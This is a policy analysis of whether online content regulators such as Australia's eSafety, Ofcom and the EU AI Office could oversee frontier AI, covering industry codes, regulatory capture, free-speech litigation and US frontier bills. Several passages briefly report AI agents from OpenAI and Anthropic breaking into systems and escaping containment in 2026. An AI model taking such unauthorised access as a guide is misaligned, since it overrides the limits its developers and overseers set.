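In April the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the associations that none of the drafts was good enough. They left parents to switch on protections that she thought should be on by default. Several important codes had no age checks, so nobody could be confident that the protections would reach children. The drafts also did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children. eSafety said she had raised similar concerns about earlier drafts since October 2024. She gave the associations until 20 May to try again.

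In June she accepted three of the nine revised codes, those for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers. She wanted changes to the other six, and said she would "move to developing mandatory standards" if she still wasn't satisfied. The associations made changes, and she registered all six on 9 September 2025. Most of their duties began in March 2026, almost 15 months after the original deadline for the drafts.

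### How the rules on AI companions changed

By June, eSafety's main complaint about companions was narrower. The drafts' measures for them didn't cover companions inside messaging services or social networks. The final codes closed that gap by requiring a social network or messaging service that adds a companion to assess how likely children are to get age-restricted material from it. The company needs age checks if the risk is high, or systems that stop the chatbot from producing such material if the risk is lower.

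*Digital Duty of Care* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that the company must assess the chatbot separately from the rest of its service, write down its method first, and use people with relevant skills. It must also tell eSafety about significant changes. A regulator of frontier AI might want similar rules for a developer's safety tests, though it would need to define "relevant skills".

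The gap in the drafts suited some of the associations' own members. Small companies that sell only companions would have had to follow the new measures, while a social network could have offered a companion without following them. This may have been an oversight, since the drafters had to fit a new product into categories that Parliament had written for older ones. But eSafety noticed the gap and got it fixed, which a captured regulator might not have done.

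Some of the other rules required little change from the biggest companies. In a letter that eSafety (2025) later released, Inman Grant assured an opposition politician that the search code's measures for people who aren't logged in "merely codify" what Google and others had long been doing. Such a code can still be useful, because it can make every company do what the best ones already do. But it would be a poor way to regulate frontier models if even the best developer's practice isn't safe enough.

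### When eSafety wrote the rules itself

Inman Grant's threat was credible because she had carried it out before. An earlier round of codes, on child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, began in April 2022. She eventually registered six but rejected two drafts as too weak, especially on child sexual abuse material. One covered messaging and dating services, and the other many websites and generative AI services. In June 2023 eSafety (2023) announced that it would write standards for both.

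Most of the codes that the eSafety Commissioner had accepted took effect in December 2023. The standards took effect in December 2024, so the companies whose associations had submitted the weakest drafts got an extra year without binding rules. Writing its own standards also had a disadvantage for eSafety, which explained in 2025 that Parliament can strike down a standard but not a code that industry drafted.

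The standards were still the more useful result for AI. One of them requires some generative AI services to test their models for child sexual abuse material, and also contains the rule that eSafety used against a "nudify" provider in 2025. The Australian rules closest to frontier oversight therefore exist because co-regulation failed and eSafety had enough expertise to take over.

### Ofcom's codes and the EU's code

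Ofcom writes its own codes after consulting companies and the public, then sends them to ministers, who put them before Parliament. In June 2026 it submitted changes to its children's code to the technology secretary, as DSIT's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) records. A company can protect its users in another way if it can show that it still meets its duties. Writing the codes takes a lot of staff time, but the staff have to learn the subject well enough to write a rule about it. In Australia, the regulator's staff strictly need to do that only when industry's draft fails.

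The EU appointed 13 independent experts to draft its code for general-purpose AI. More than 1,000 organisations and people contributed, including model developers, academics and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025 after three drafts, about two months late (Paul Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, 2025).

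The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. A developer that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Developers that don't sign have to prove compliance in their own way. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of the most advanced models. Those that sign it promise to write a safety framework and to report to the AI Office on each such model around the time they release it.

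Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

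Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and warned that other developers might get more requests for information. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision that relies on the code, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials interpret it.

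OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026, and the AI Office still sent both formal requests for information. That suggests the office hasn't become too friendly with them, but also that following the code, or at least promising to, didn't keep their models contained.

### The case for codes

The best-known theory behind this kind of regulation comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines and finally closing the business only if the company keeps refusing to cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. Companies have a reason to cooperate at that stage as long as they believe the regulator can go as far as closing them down.

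They also proposed letting each company write its own rules, which a regulator would approve and then enforce. The company knows its own operations, so its rules should fit better than general ones, and it can change them faster than a legislature can change a law. Frontier AI regulation is already similar. Under the EU's safety chapter, each developer writes its own safety framework, and the AI Office can ask whether the developer has followed it.

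The Australian codes fit the pyramid quite well. eSafety started with requests, moved to written objections, and threatened a standard only near the end. In the first round it rejected two drafts in the end, but in the second it registered all nine codes. Perhaps the associations had learned that eSafety would act on its threats. But eSafety also had a reason to settle, because writing two standards after the first round had taken it about a year.

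The evidence is mixed on whether industry-drafted codes are quick, as supporters often claim. Australia's second round of industry codes took 14 months from the request to the last registration. Ofcom's staff wrote their codes themselves in about a year and a half, and experts wrote the EU code in about ten months. Codes may be quicker to update, which matters more for a technology whose tests can be out of date within weeks.

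The stronger argument for letting industry draft the codes is that companies know technical details that regulators don't. Google's engineers know which search results a filter can blur reliably, and an official who guesses may write a rule that nobody can follow. Frontier developers have even more of this private knowledge, including how much a safety test costs, how often it gives a false alarm, and which security measures would slow their researchers down.

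However, the threat at the top of the pyramid, that the regulator will write its own standard, also depends on expertise. eSafety could credibly threaten to write a standard on child sexual abuse material because it had worked on the subject for years. If developers offered a content regulator a weak code on testing for hacking ability, and the regulator couldn't write a better one, the developers could wait rather than improve their code.

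### The case for capture

In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Inman Grant recommended the codes to the public as what the industry "itself considers to be proportionate and feasible". She meant this as reassurance, but critics of co-regulation could quote the same words as an objection. The companies knew much more than anyone else about what was feasible, and they had an obvious interest in what everyone else believed was feasible.

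ChildFund's *Co-regulation fails young people* (2022) compared the first Australian drafts with codes that regulators had written in other countries. The Australian drafts set teenagers' accounts to maximum privacy only up to the age of 16, instead of 18, and would have let companies collect children's precise location. Only 14% of the teenagers in its poll trusted social media companies to write the rules. Reset Tech Australia's *Does digital co-regulation function in children’s best interests?* (2024) also found that industry drafting led to weaker protection, and suggested that governments consider regulating high-risk matters directly. Both groups campaign for children, and ChildFund compared drafts rather than finished codes, but the differences they found were specific and all favoured the companies.

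In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should show that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this. The evidence from the second Australian round mostly doesn't meet that standard, because the drafts moved towards eSafety's position between April and September 2025. But eSafety may have asked only for what it thought the industry associations would accept, and the published correspondence wouldn't show that.

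Capture can also happen through jobs. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, but another may be tough to show the skills that companies pay for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the US financial markets regulator to defend companies against it had mostly been tougher enforcers beforehand.

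An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model is a little like those lawyers, because the discovery advertises the evaluator's skill. An official who decides whether a developer's safety case is good enough is more like a patent examiner, because a lenient decision pleases the company and may never attract attention. A frontier regulator should therefore worry more about the officials who judge safety cases, and might make them wait longer than evaluators before joining a developer.

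People also move from industry to regulators. Inman Grant told Australian television that her 22 years in the technology sector made companies' failure to stop the sharing of child abuse images more disturbing, because "I know what they are capable of" (The Guardian, *Big tech not stopping online sharing of child abuse images*, 2025). Her background doesn't seem to have made her lenient toward the industry. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. A frontier regulator that refused to hire from developers would rule out many of the people who can do the work.

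Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the close, repeated contact that builds cooperation also makes capture easier. They proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a place in the negotiations, and the same right to sue as the regulator. Australia adopted little of this. The associations invited more than 250 organisations and individuals to comment on the drafts in late 2024, but they ran the consultation themselves and decided what to do with the comments.

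The Australian government has since lost some of its enthusiasm for codes. In the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), ministers supported in principle the review's recommendation that eSafety write mandatory codes itself. But their September 2026 draft bill for a digital duty of care would have replaced the codes and standards with a general duty and allowed eSafety to publish guidelines on how to meet it, according to Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026).

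Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after the government made a deal with the Greens. Jacqueline So reported in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) that the bill is also meant to let Australians sue social media companies that harm them. That right to sue is at least part of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. If the final Act keeps the draft's repeal and timetable, the codes will stop applying around the end of 2027, less than two years after most of them took effect.

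### Policy staff and the people who train models

The codes gave eSafety regular contact with people like Jennifer Duxbury, director of policy, regulatory affairs and research at the platforms' association, DIGI, who spoke for it in *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). The companies' own lawyers, lobbyists and safety staff support the associations, and they know about age checks, moderation and what a product team will agree to. Google and Microsoft also build frontier models, but the person at Google who negotiates over blurred search results probably has little to do with training Gemini.

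Such contacts still have some value, because a good policy manager knows which documents exist and can find the right engineer in an emergency. But that manager also influences what the regulator hears and when. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had got into a public website, and nothing public suggests that eSafety's contacts in the industry helped officials find out sooner.

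The EU's taskforce may produce better contacts, since its members have to discuss model evaluations and security. But each company chooses whom to send, and one that wants to influence a rule will send someone who is good at that. AISI, by contrast, deals with technical staff because it brings them something they can use, such as a newly discovered way around their model's safeguards.

A content regulator could improve its contacts at AI developers before it can test models itself. Ofcom can already require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the company's answers to the regulator. A frontier code could also require each developer to name the people in charge of training, evaluation and security, and to let the regulator speak to them without a policy manager present.

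## Free-speech opposition and the standing of these regulators

Many technology companies know content regulators best from disputes over censorship. If the critics who accuse an agency of censorship would also fight it over access to frontier models, its content-harm mandate could make overseeing those models harder.

### The objections and the replies

Suppose a woman asks a platform to remove a news photograph of a topless protest she took part in, saying it is an intimate image she never agreed to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act penalises the platform only for wrongly keeping the picture, so a moderator who isn't sure will probably delete it. Unlike US copyright law, the Act gives people no formal way to contest a removal.

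Powerful people could exploit the Take It Down Act. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the House for advancing the bill the following month over civil-liberties groups' objections. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, thinks a few changes to the Act's ambiguous wording and narrow exceptions would make it easier to defend in court.

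Supporters reply that the Act covers one kind of image and requires a signed request. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, calls the law narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is the test a US court would probably apply. American courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it makes platforms remove material because of its subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains. The government can still win if the law is narrow enough and the need great enough. No court appears to have ruled on the Act's removal duty.

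Rules on lawful material draw a different complaint. Australia's codes restrict pornography and other content that adults may legally see. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), published by AEI, a conservative American think tank, argues that eSafety extended the codes to chatbots based on anecdotes. eSafety answers that the codes protect children and leave adults free to see the material. But adults may have to prove their age first, and some will stay away rather than hand over identification.

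Ofcom's main defence is that it judges a company's systems, not individual posts. Scott, who sat on one of Ofcom's advisory committees until February 2026, writes in *UK's Online Safety Push Pits Expectations Versus Reality* (Scott, 2026) that the Online Safety Act was designed to avoid creating a "Ministry of Truth". The distinction is real, but a platform that must reduce the risk of illegal posts may still delete some legal ones. Scott also describes pressure from the many British politicians and campaigners who think Ofcom does too little.

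The third complaint is that if one country can order a platform to delete a post worldwide, the strictest government decides what everyone may read. Regulators reply that a company serving people in their country should obey its laws, as a foreign carmaker must. This argument is persuasive when a regulator wants a change for people in its own country, but much less so when it wants the change worldwide.

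### eSafety's court cases

eSafety made exactly that kind of demand in April 2024, after a man stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church. X hid footage of the attack from Australian users, but eSafety went to court to have it hidden everywhere, because Australians could get round the block with a VPN. It dropped the case in June. X declared that "freedom of speech has prevailed", according to iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*, while the commissioner said that the case had been a useful test of her new powers.

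eSafety has done better when it asked for information. In February 2023 it ordered Twitter to report on its efforts against child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp the next month, and X argued that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. It lost that argument in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025. In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered X, with its consent, to pay A$650,000, as eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports. The dispute took three years and concerned what Twitter had done up to January 2023. A frontier regulator that waited so long would be reading about models nobody used any more.

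X won the next case, on 12 August 2026. eSafety wanted X to follow a standard for messaging services as well as the code for social media, because X's users can message each other. Justice Elizabeth Raper ruled that Australian law puts each service in a single category. She reasoned that the commissioner could otherwise "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model", according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*. The ruling was about how to read a statute rather than about free speech. A frontier developer could bring a similar case over the definition of a frontier model.

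The most instructive case for frontier oversight is *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*, which concerned an informal request to X. In May 2024 Celine Baumgarten criticised a "queer club" at a Melbourne primary school in a post on X. eSafety's staff decided that the post did not meet the legal definition of abuse, but asked X to check it against the company's terms of service. A tribunal held that it could review the request as an official decision, and the Full Federal Court dismissed eSafety's appeal on 18 February 2026 (Federal Court of Australia, 2026). AUSPUBLAW's *The Government is not the same as us* defends the idea behind the ruling, arguing that officials should answer for such requests because people obey an official who seems to have authority, whether or not the law supports the order.

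The opposition's communications spokeswoman said the court had found that eSafety acted outside its powers. eSafety points out that one of the three judges was inclined to think it could make informal requests and the others left the question open. It has since changed its template to make clear that a platform doesn't have to comply.

Overseeing frontier models depends heavily on such requests. AISI asks for early access, and Britain's AI minister asked developers not to release systems they couldn't control. A developer can refuse AISI fairly safely, but it might hesitate to refuse a content regulator that could also fine it over deepfakes. The same request from that regulator would therefore look more like an order, and a court might treat it as one.

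### 4chan and Ofcom's unpaid fines

The message board 4chan has no staff or property in Britain. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 because foreign government agencies are generally immune from American lawsuits. He wrote that the forums had tried to use US courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). Contreras did not decide the free-speech question, but suggested that American courts might well refuse to enforce Ofcom's fines.

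Ofcom therefore won the case but may never collect the money. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that companies had paid two of the 11 fines it had issued under the Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were carrying on as before. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), by 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, calls the testimony an admission of defeat. But Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to around 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all Byrne's clients.

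A frontier developer with a London office and paying British customers is in a much weaker position than 4chan to resist Ofcom. Large companies also tend to fight Ofcom in British courts, where the regulator has done well. On 30 October the High Court rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to Ofcom's demands for detailed moderation data. X had called its notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator", according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The judgment should help Ofcom if Parliament ever gives it a reason to ask AI companies for test results.

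### Pressure from Washington

In November 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, to give evidence about the "harms imposed by these foreign laws". In his letter (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), he called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" and cited the bishop case. Inman Grant, who is American, declined on 2 December. Jordan wrote again on 30 December, pointedly adding that courts had made US citizens abroad testify.

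Jordan's committee has also subpoenaed companies' correspondence with foreign regulators. In March 2026 it reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that they must hand over this correspondence (*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, House Judiciary Committee, 2026). The committee says it has already received thousands of documents. An EU official who emails OpenAI about a model's safeguards now has to consider that the message could appear in a congressional report on censorship, even if the message has nothing to do with speech.

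The State Department went further on 23 December 2025, when it barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. None was a serving regulator, but a similar ban on AI Office staff would be a practical problem because most leading developers keep their engineers and many of their computers in the United States.

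The EU's Grok case shows how such pressure might affect a decision. According to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026), the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's office delayed opening the case during a tariff dispute with the United States over Greenland. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the delay "a big mistake". It can't have been long, since the scandal broke around the end of 2025 and the case opened on 26 January.

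Congress may make it easier to sue foreign regulators in American courts. The GRANITE Act, now before both houses, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's lawsuit. If the act passed and Ofcom also supervised frontier models, an American company could sue Ofcom in the US over its content orders while Ofcom was negotiating access to that company's next model.

### The FTC on both sides

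The FTC is one of the critics of the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about the two laws, warning that the companies might break American consumer law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy a foreign government. Nine months later the FTC began enforcing an American law that requires platforms to remove certain content.

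Others accuse the FTC of targeting speech. It had demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand, finding it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The following month Riana Pfefferkorn, a specialist in internet law, argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the FTC's settlement with the pornography company Aylo was a way to control legal speech under cover of fighting child abuse.

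Pfefferkorn also argued that American prosecutors can use what a platform finds in its users' files because the platform searches them voluntarily. If a government agency orders the search, a court may treat it as an unconstitutional warrantless search and exclude the evidence. On this view, the FTC made abusers harder to convict because it acted in a field it didn't understand, and a content regulator that takes on frontier models could make the same kind of mistake.

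### What the public wants

Online safety rules are popular even where people doubt they work. YouGov found in the summer of 2025 that 69% of Britons supported the new age checks, but only about a quarter thought they would be effective. A YouGov poll from November 2024 found that 77% of Australians backed a social media ban for under-16s.

Support for regulating AI is about as high. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80% of American adults, including large majorities of both parties' supporters, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In Britain, 72% of respondents to a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

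These polls mostly measure opinion on rules and provide little evidence of who people think should enforce them. Someone can want strict AI laws and still distrust Ofcom. The opponents in the disputes above are a few companies, politicians and campaign groups, so broad public support wouldn't necessarily stop them from suing a regulator or cutting its budget.

### Would the critics oppose frontier oversight too?

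Republicans in Congress have already extended their suspicion of speech regulation to AI testing. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a 2025 Senate Commerce Committee report from Senator Ted Cruz's staff, accuses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of becoming the "Thought Police". Congress created CISA unanimously in 2018 to protect computer networks and critical infrastructure, but during later elections its staff passed reports of alleged misinformation to social media companies. CISA's defenders would say that the companies remained free to ignore those reports.

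The committee therefore wants Congress, before it considers any new federal AI regulation, to restrain the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, from "curtailing speech." CAISI tests models and has never had a mandate covering harmful content, so keeping frontier oversight separate from speech regulators may not protect it from those regulators' critics.

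However, Republicans don't object to every kind of AI safety work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send the full House a bill for a national programme to report and track flaws in AI systems. The bill even requires the standards agency running the programme to consult CISA. The programme would be voluntary, which makes it easier to support, but the vote suggests that work on security flaws doesn't worry politicians as work on "misinformation" does.

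Companies also distinguish between regulation of content and regulation of dangerous capabilities. xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, although X, which has the same owner, has fought content regulators in several countries. Signing is easy, and xAI might resist an actual inspection, but it was willing to make the EU some commitments about dangerous capabilities.

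Some objections would have nothing to do with speech, as when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI.

### Whether a model's output is speech

American developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects their models. A chatbot produces text, people have a right to receive information, and the Supreme Court has said that creating and spreading information is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court added that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. A developer might say it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way.

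The opposing argument is that nobody at the company intends to express a particular answer or even knows what it will be. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform still makes a protected choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, after a mother sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide. At that early stage, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold that it was, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question since.

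Much of frontier oversight could go ahead however the free-speech dispute is resolved. A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft regulates security, and hardly anyone would call it censorship. The same is true of a limit on which engineers may use an unreleased model, since the company isn't publishing anything.

Reporting duties are a little riskier, because they make a company speak. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been more lenient towards laws that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures. In 2024 X persuaded an appeals court that a Californian law requiring it to report how it handles hate speech and similar material was probably unconstitutional. But in August 2026 a judge dismissed its suit against a New York law requiring similar reports, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (2026). A model's score on a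 hacking test is more factual than a company's view of what counts as hate speech, so a law requiring developers to disclose such scores should be easier to defend.

A ban on publishing a model's weights would face the most serious free-speech challenge. Lower courts have held that computer code can be protected as speech when it communicates ideas. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption code abroad, though the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. But a developer that wanted to release a model for anyone to download could still cite the lower-court rulings on code.

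Rules about a model's answers come closest to content regulation. If an agency required chatbots to refuse questions about making a pathogen more infectious, it would be restricting information because of its subject. The government would have a strong reason, but it would have to show that the rule didn't also stop students and doctors from getting ordinary answers. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from Representative Harriet Hageman's office, describes a bill that would give Americans a legal remedy when federal agencies censor expression on AI platforms. The White House framework behind the bill is aimed at partisan or ideological pressure, and an agency's request about pathogens shouldn't count as that.

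An agency that has spent years telling companies which posts to remove would find that harder to prove than one that has only tested models. It would also risk losing its work on frontier models in a dispute over something else, as the FTC lost several unrelated powers in 1980 when its opponents joined forces.

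## Where legislators have placed frontier oversight

Legislators in the United States have mostly chosen agencies other than those that police online harm to oversee frontier models, which suggests that online harm regulators are not the natural choice. Three major federal proposals in December 2026 would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department instead of giving the job to the FTC. California sends developers' incident reports to its emergency services office, and New York has turned to its financial regulator.

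| Law or proposal | Office in charge | Who tests the models | Who can fine or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New office in Commerce | Private verifiers | In the July version, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model and the Attorney General can seek fines |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
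| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | The developer | The state attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer | The state attorney general can seek fines |

### The federal proposals

None of the three federal proposals is law. Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, both Democrats, proposed FRONTIER and MONITOR. Two Democrats and a Republican wrote the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate it as the strongest of the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The act would have officials test a model before the developer released it or used it internally, and would let the Commerce Department's existing testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

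The first version of FRONTIER, from July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

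An order like that would apply even to a model that only the developer's own engineers use. Neither the FTC nor Ofcom can stop that use without going to court or getting a new law. The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The FTC would therefore have had no part in the most serious decisions. It also wouldn't have handled ordinary fines, which the bill left to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who opted in. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

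### California and New York

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a specialist body, the Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such board. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

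California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. It routinely takes in urgent reports and alerts the right people. It doesn't normally judge capability evaluations, but SB 53 doesn't require it to approve models or decide whether a developer's tests were good enough. The office could still matter a good deal, because its staff will be among the first officials in the country to read such reports about frontier AI regularly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

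New York's legislature originally wanted incident reports to go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that she and legislators had agreed instead to create an office in the Department of Financial Services that would assess large frontier developers and publish yearly reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

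The Department of Financial Services regulates banks and insurers and has no background in online content, but its supervisory experience suits the job fairly well. Its examiners regularly read a bank's own account of its risks and decide whether to believe it. Since 2017 its cybersecurity rule has required financial companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. In 2015 it also began licensing cryptocurrency businesses, which were new to it. If New York's office works well, that will suggest that experience supervising risky companies is more useful than experience removing harmful posts. The office will still need people who understand models, and bank examiners are no better at testing them than online safety investigators are.

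The attorneys general of New York and California will handle both frontier AI violations and online harms to children. New York's enforces a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds for children, and California's enforces laws on children's privacy. But their frontier role is to sue developers that break the rules, which takes skills lawyers already have, and neither state asked its attorney general to run evaluations.

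### What the sponsors said

The sponsors have said much more about why frontier AI needs regulation than about why Commerce should do it. In September, Trahan complained that existing federal governance was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). Jacobs objected that "the companies write their own rules", and Republican Celeste Maloy wanted "an outside set of eyes" on their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These arguments would support giving the job to the FTC as much as to Commerce. None of the sponsors seems to have publicly justified the choice by citing technical staff, security clearances or speed.

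One likely reason for choosing Commerce is that it already has the testing centre, CAISI, and the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips. A bipartisan Senate bill of December 2024 proposed an AI Safety Review Office there to guard against extreme risks such as chemical and biological weapons, MeriTalk reported. The senators' earlier framework had also considered the Energy Department, a council of agencies and a new agency. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for a testing programme. Its nuclear weapons laboratories have scientists with security clearances and computers built for classified work. Legislators who worry mainly about weapons and cyberattacks tend to look for a department that already deals with national security, which is outside the FTC's work.

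The need for technical staff can explain only part of where legislators placed oversight. The SAFE AI Act needs government evaluators, so it makes sense to build on a team of them. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, private verifiers would do the testing, and the regulator would spend much of its time writing rules, licensing verifiers and reading reports. Neither bill gives this work to the FTC, which might have been able to do it. The FTC's lawyers could learn much of it, provided they had a few technologists to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

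Distrust of the FTC may have played some part. When Lina Khan, a Democrat, chaired the agency, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to ask how it planned to regulate AI, including the "constitutionally protected speech" used to train models, without explicit authority from Congress. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he also warned against a "new regulatory superstructure" for AI, so he was no keener on a new agency. Democrats have had their own reasons to distrust the FTC since it lost its independence, though the Commerce Department has never been independent either.

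### The testing centre in Commerce

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If legislators chose Commerce for this centre's expertise, they were relying on a struggling team. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of the government's standards agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Four months later the centre was "tiny", still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

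Its independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That might help them get a quick decision about a dangerous model, but it might also let the White House see an awkward test result before anyone else. Because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anything had changed.

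The White House has relied on the intelligence services for part of its AI policy. In October it put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Hashim and colleagues. The intelligence director can see secret evidence about foreign hackers, which neither the FTC nor CAISI can count on seeing. But an intelligence service is badly suited to explaining its decisions to the public.

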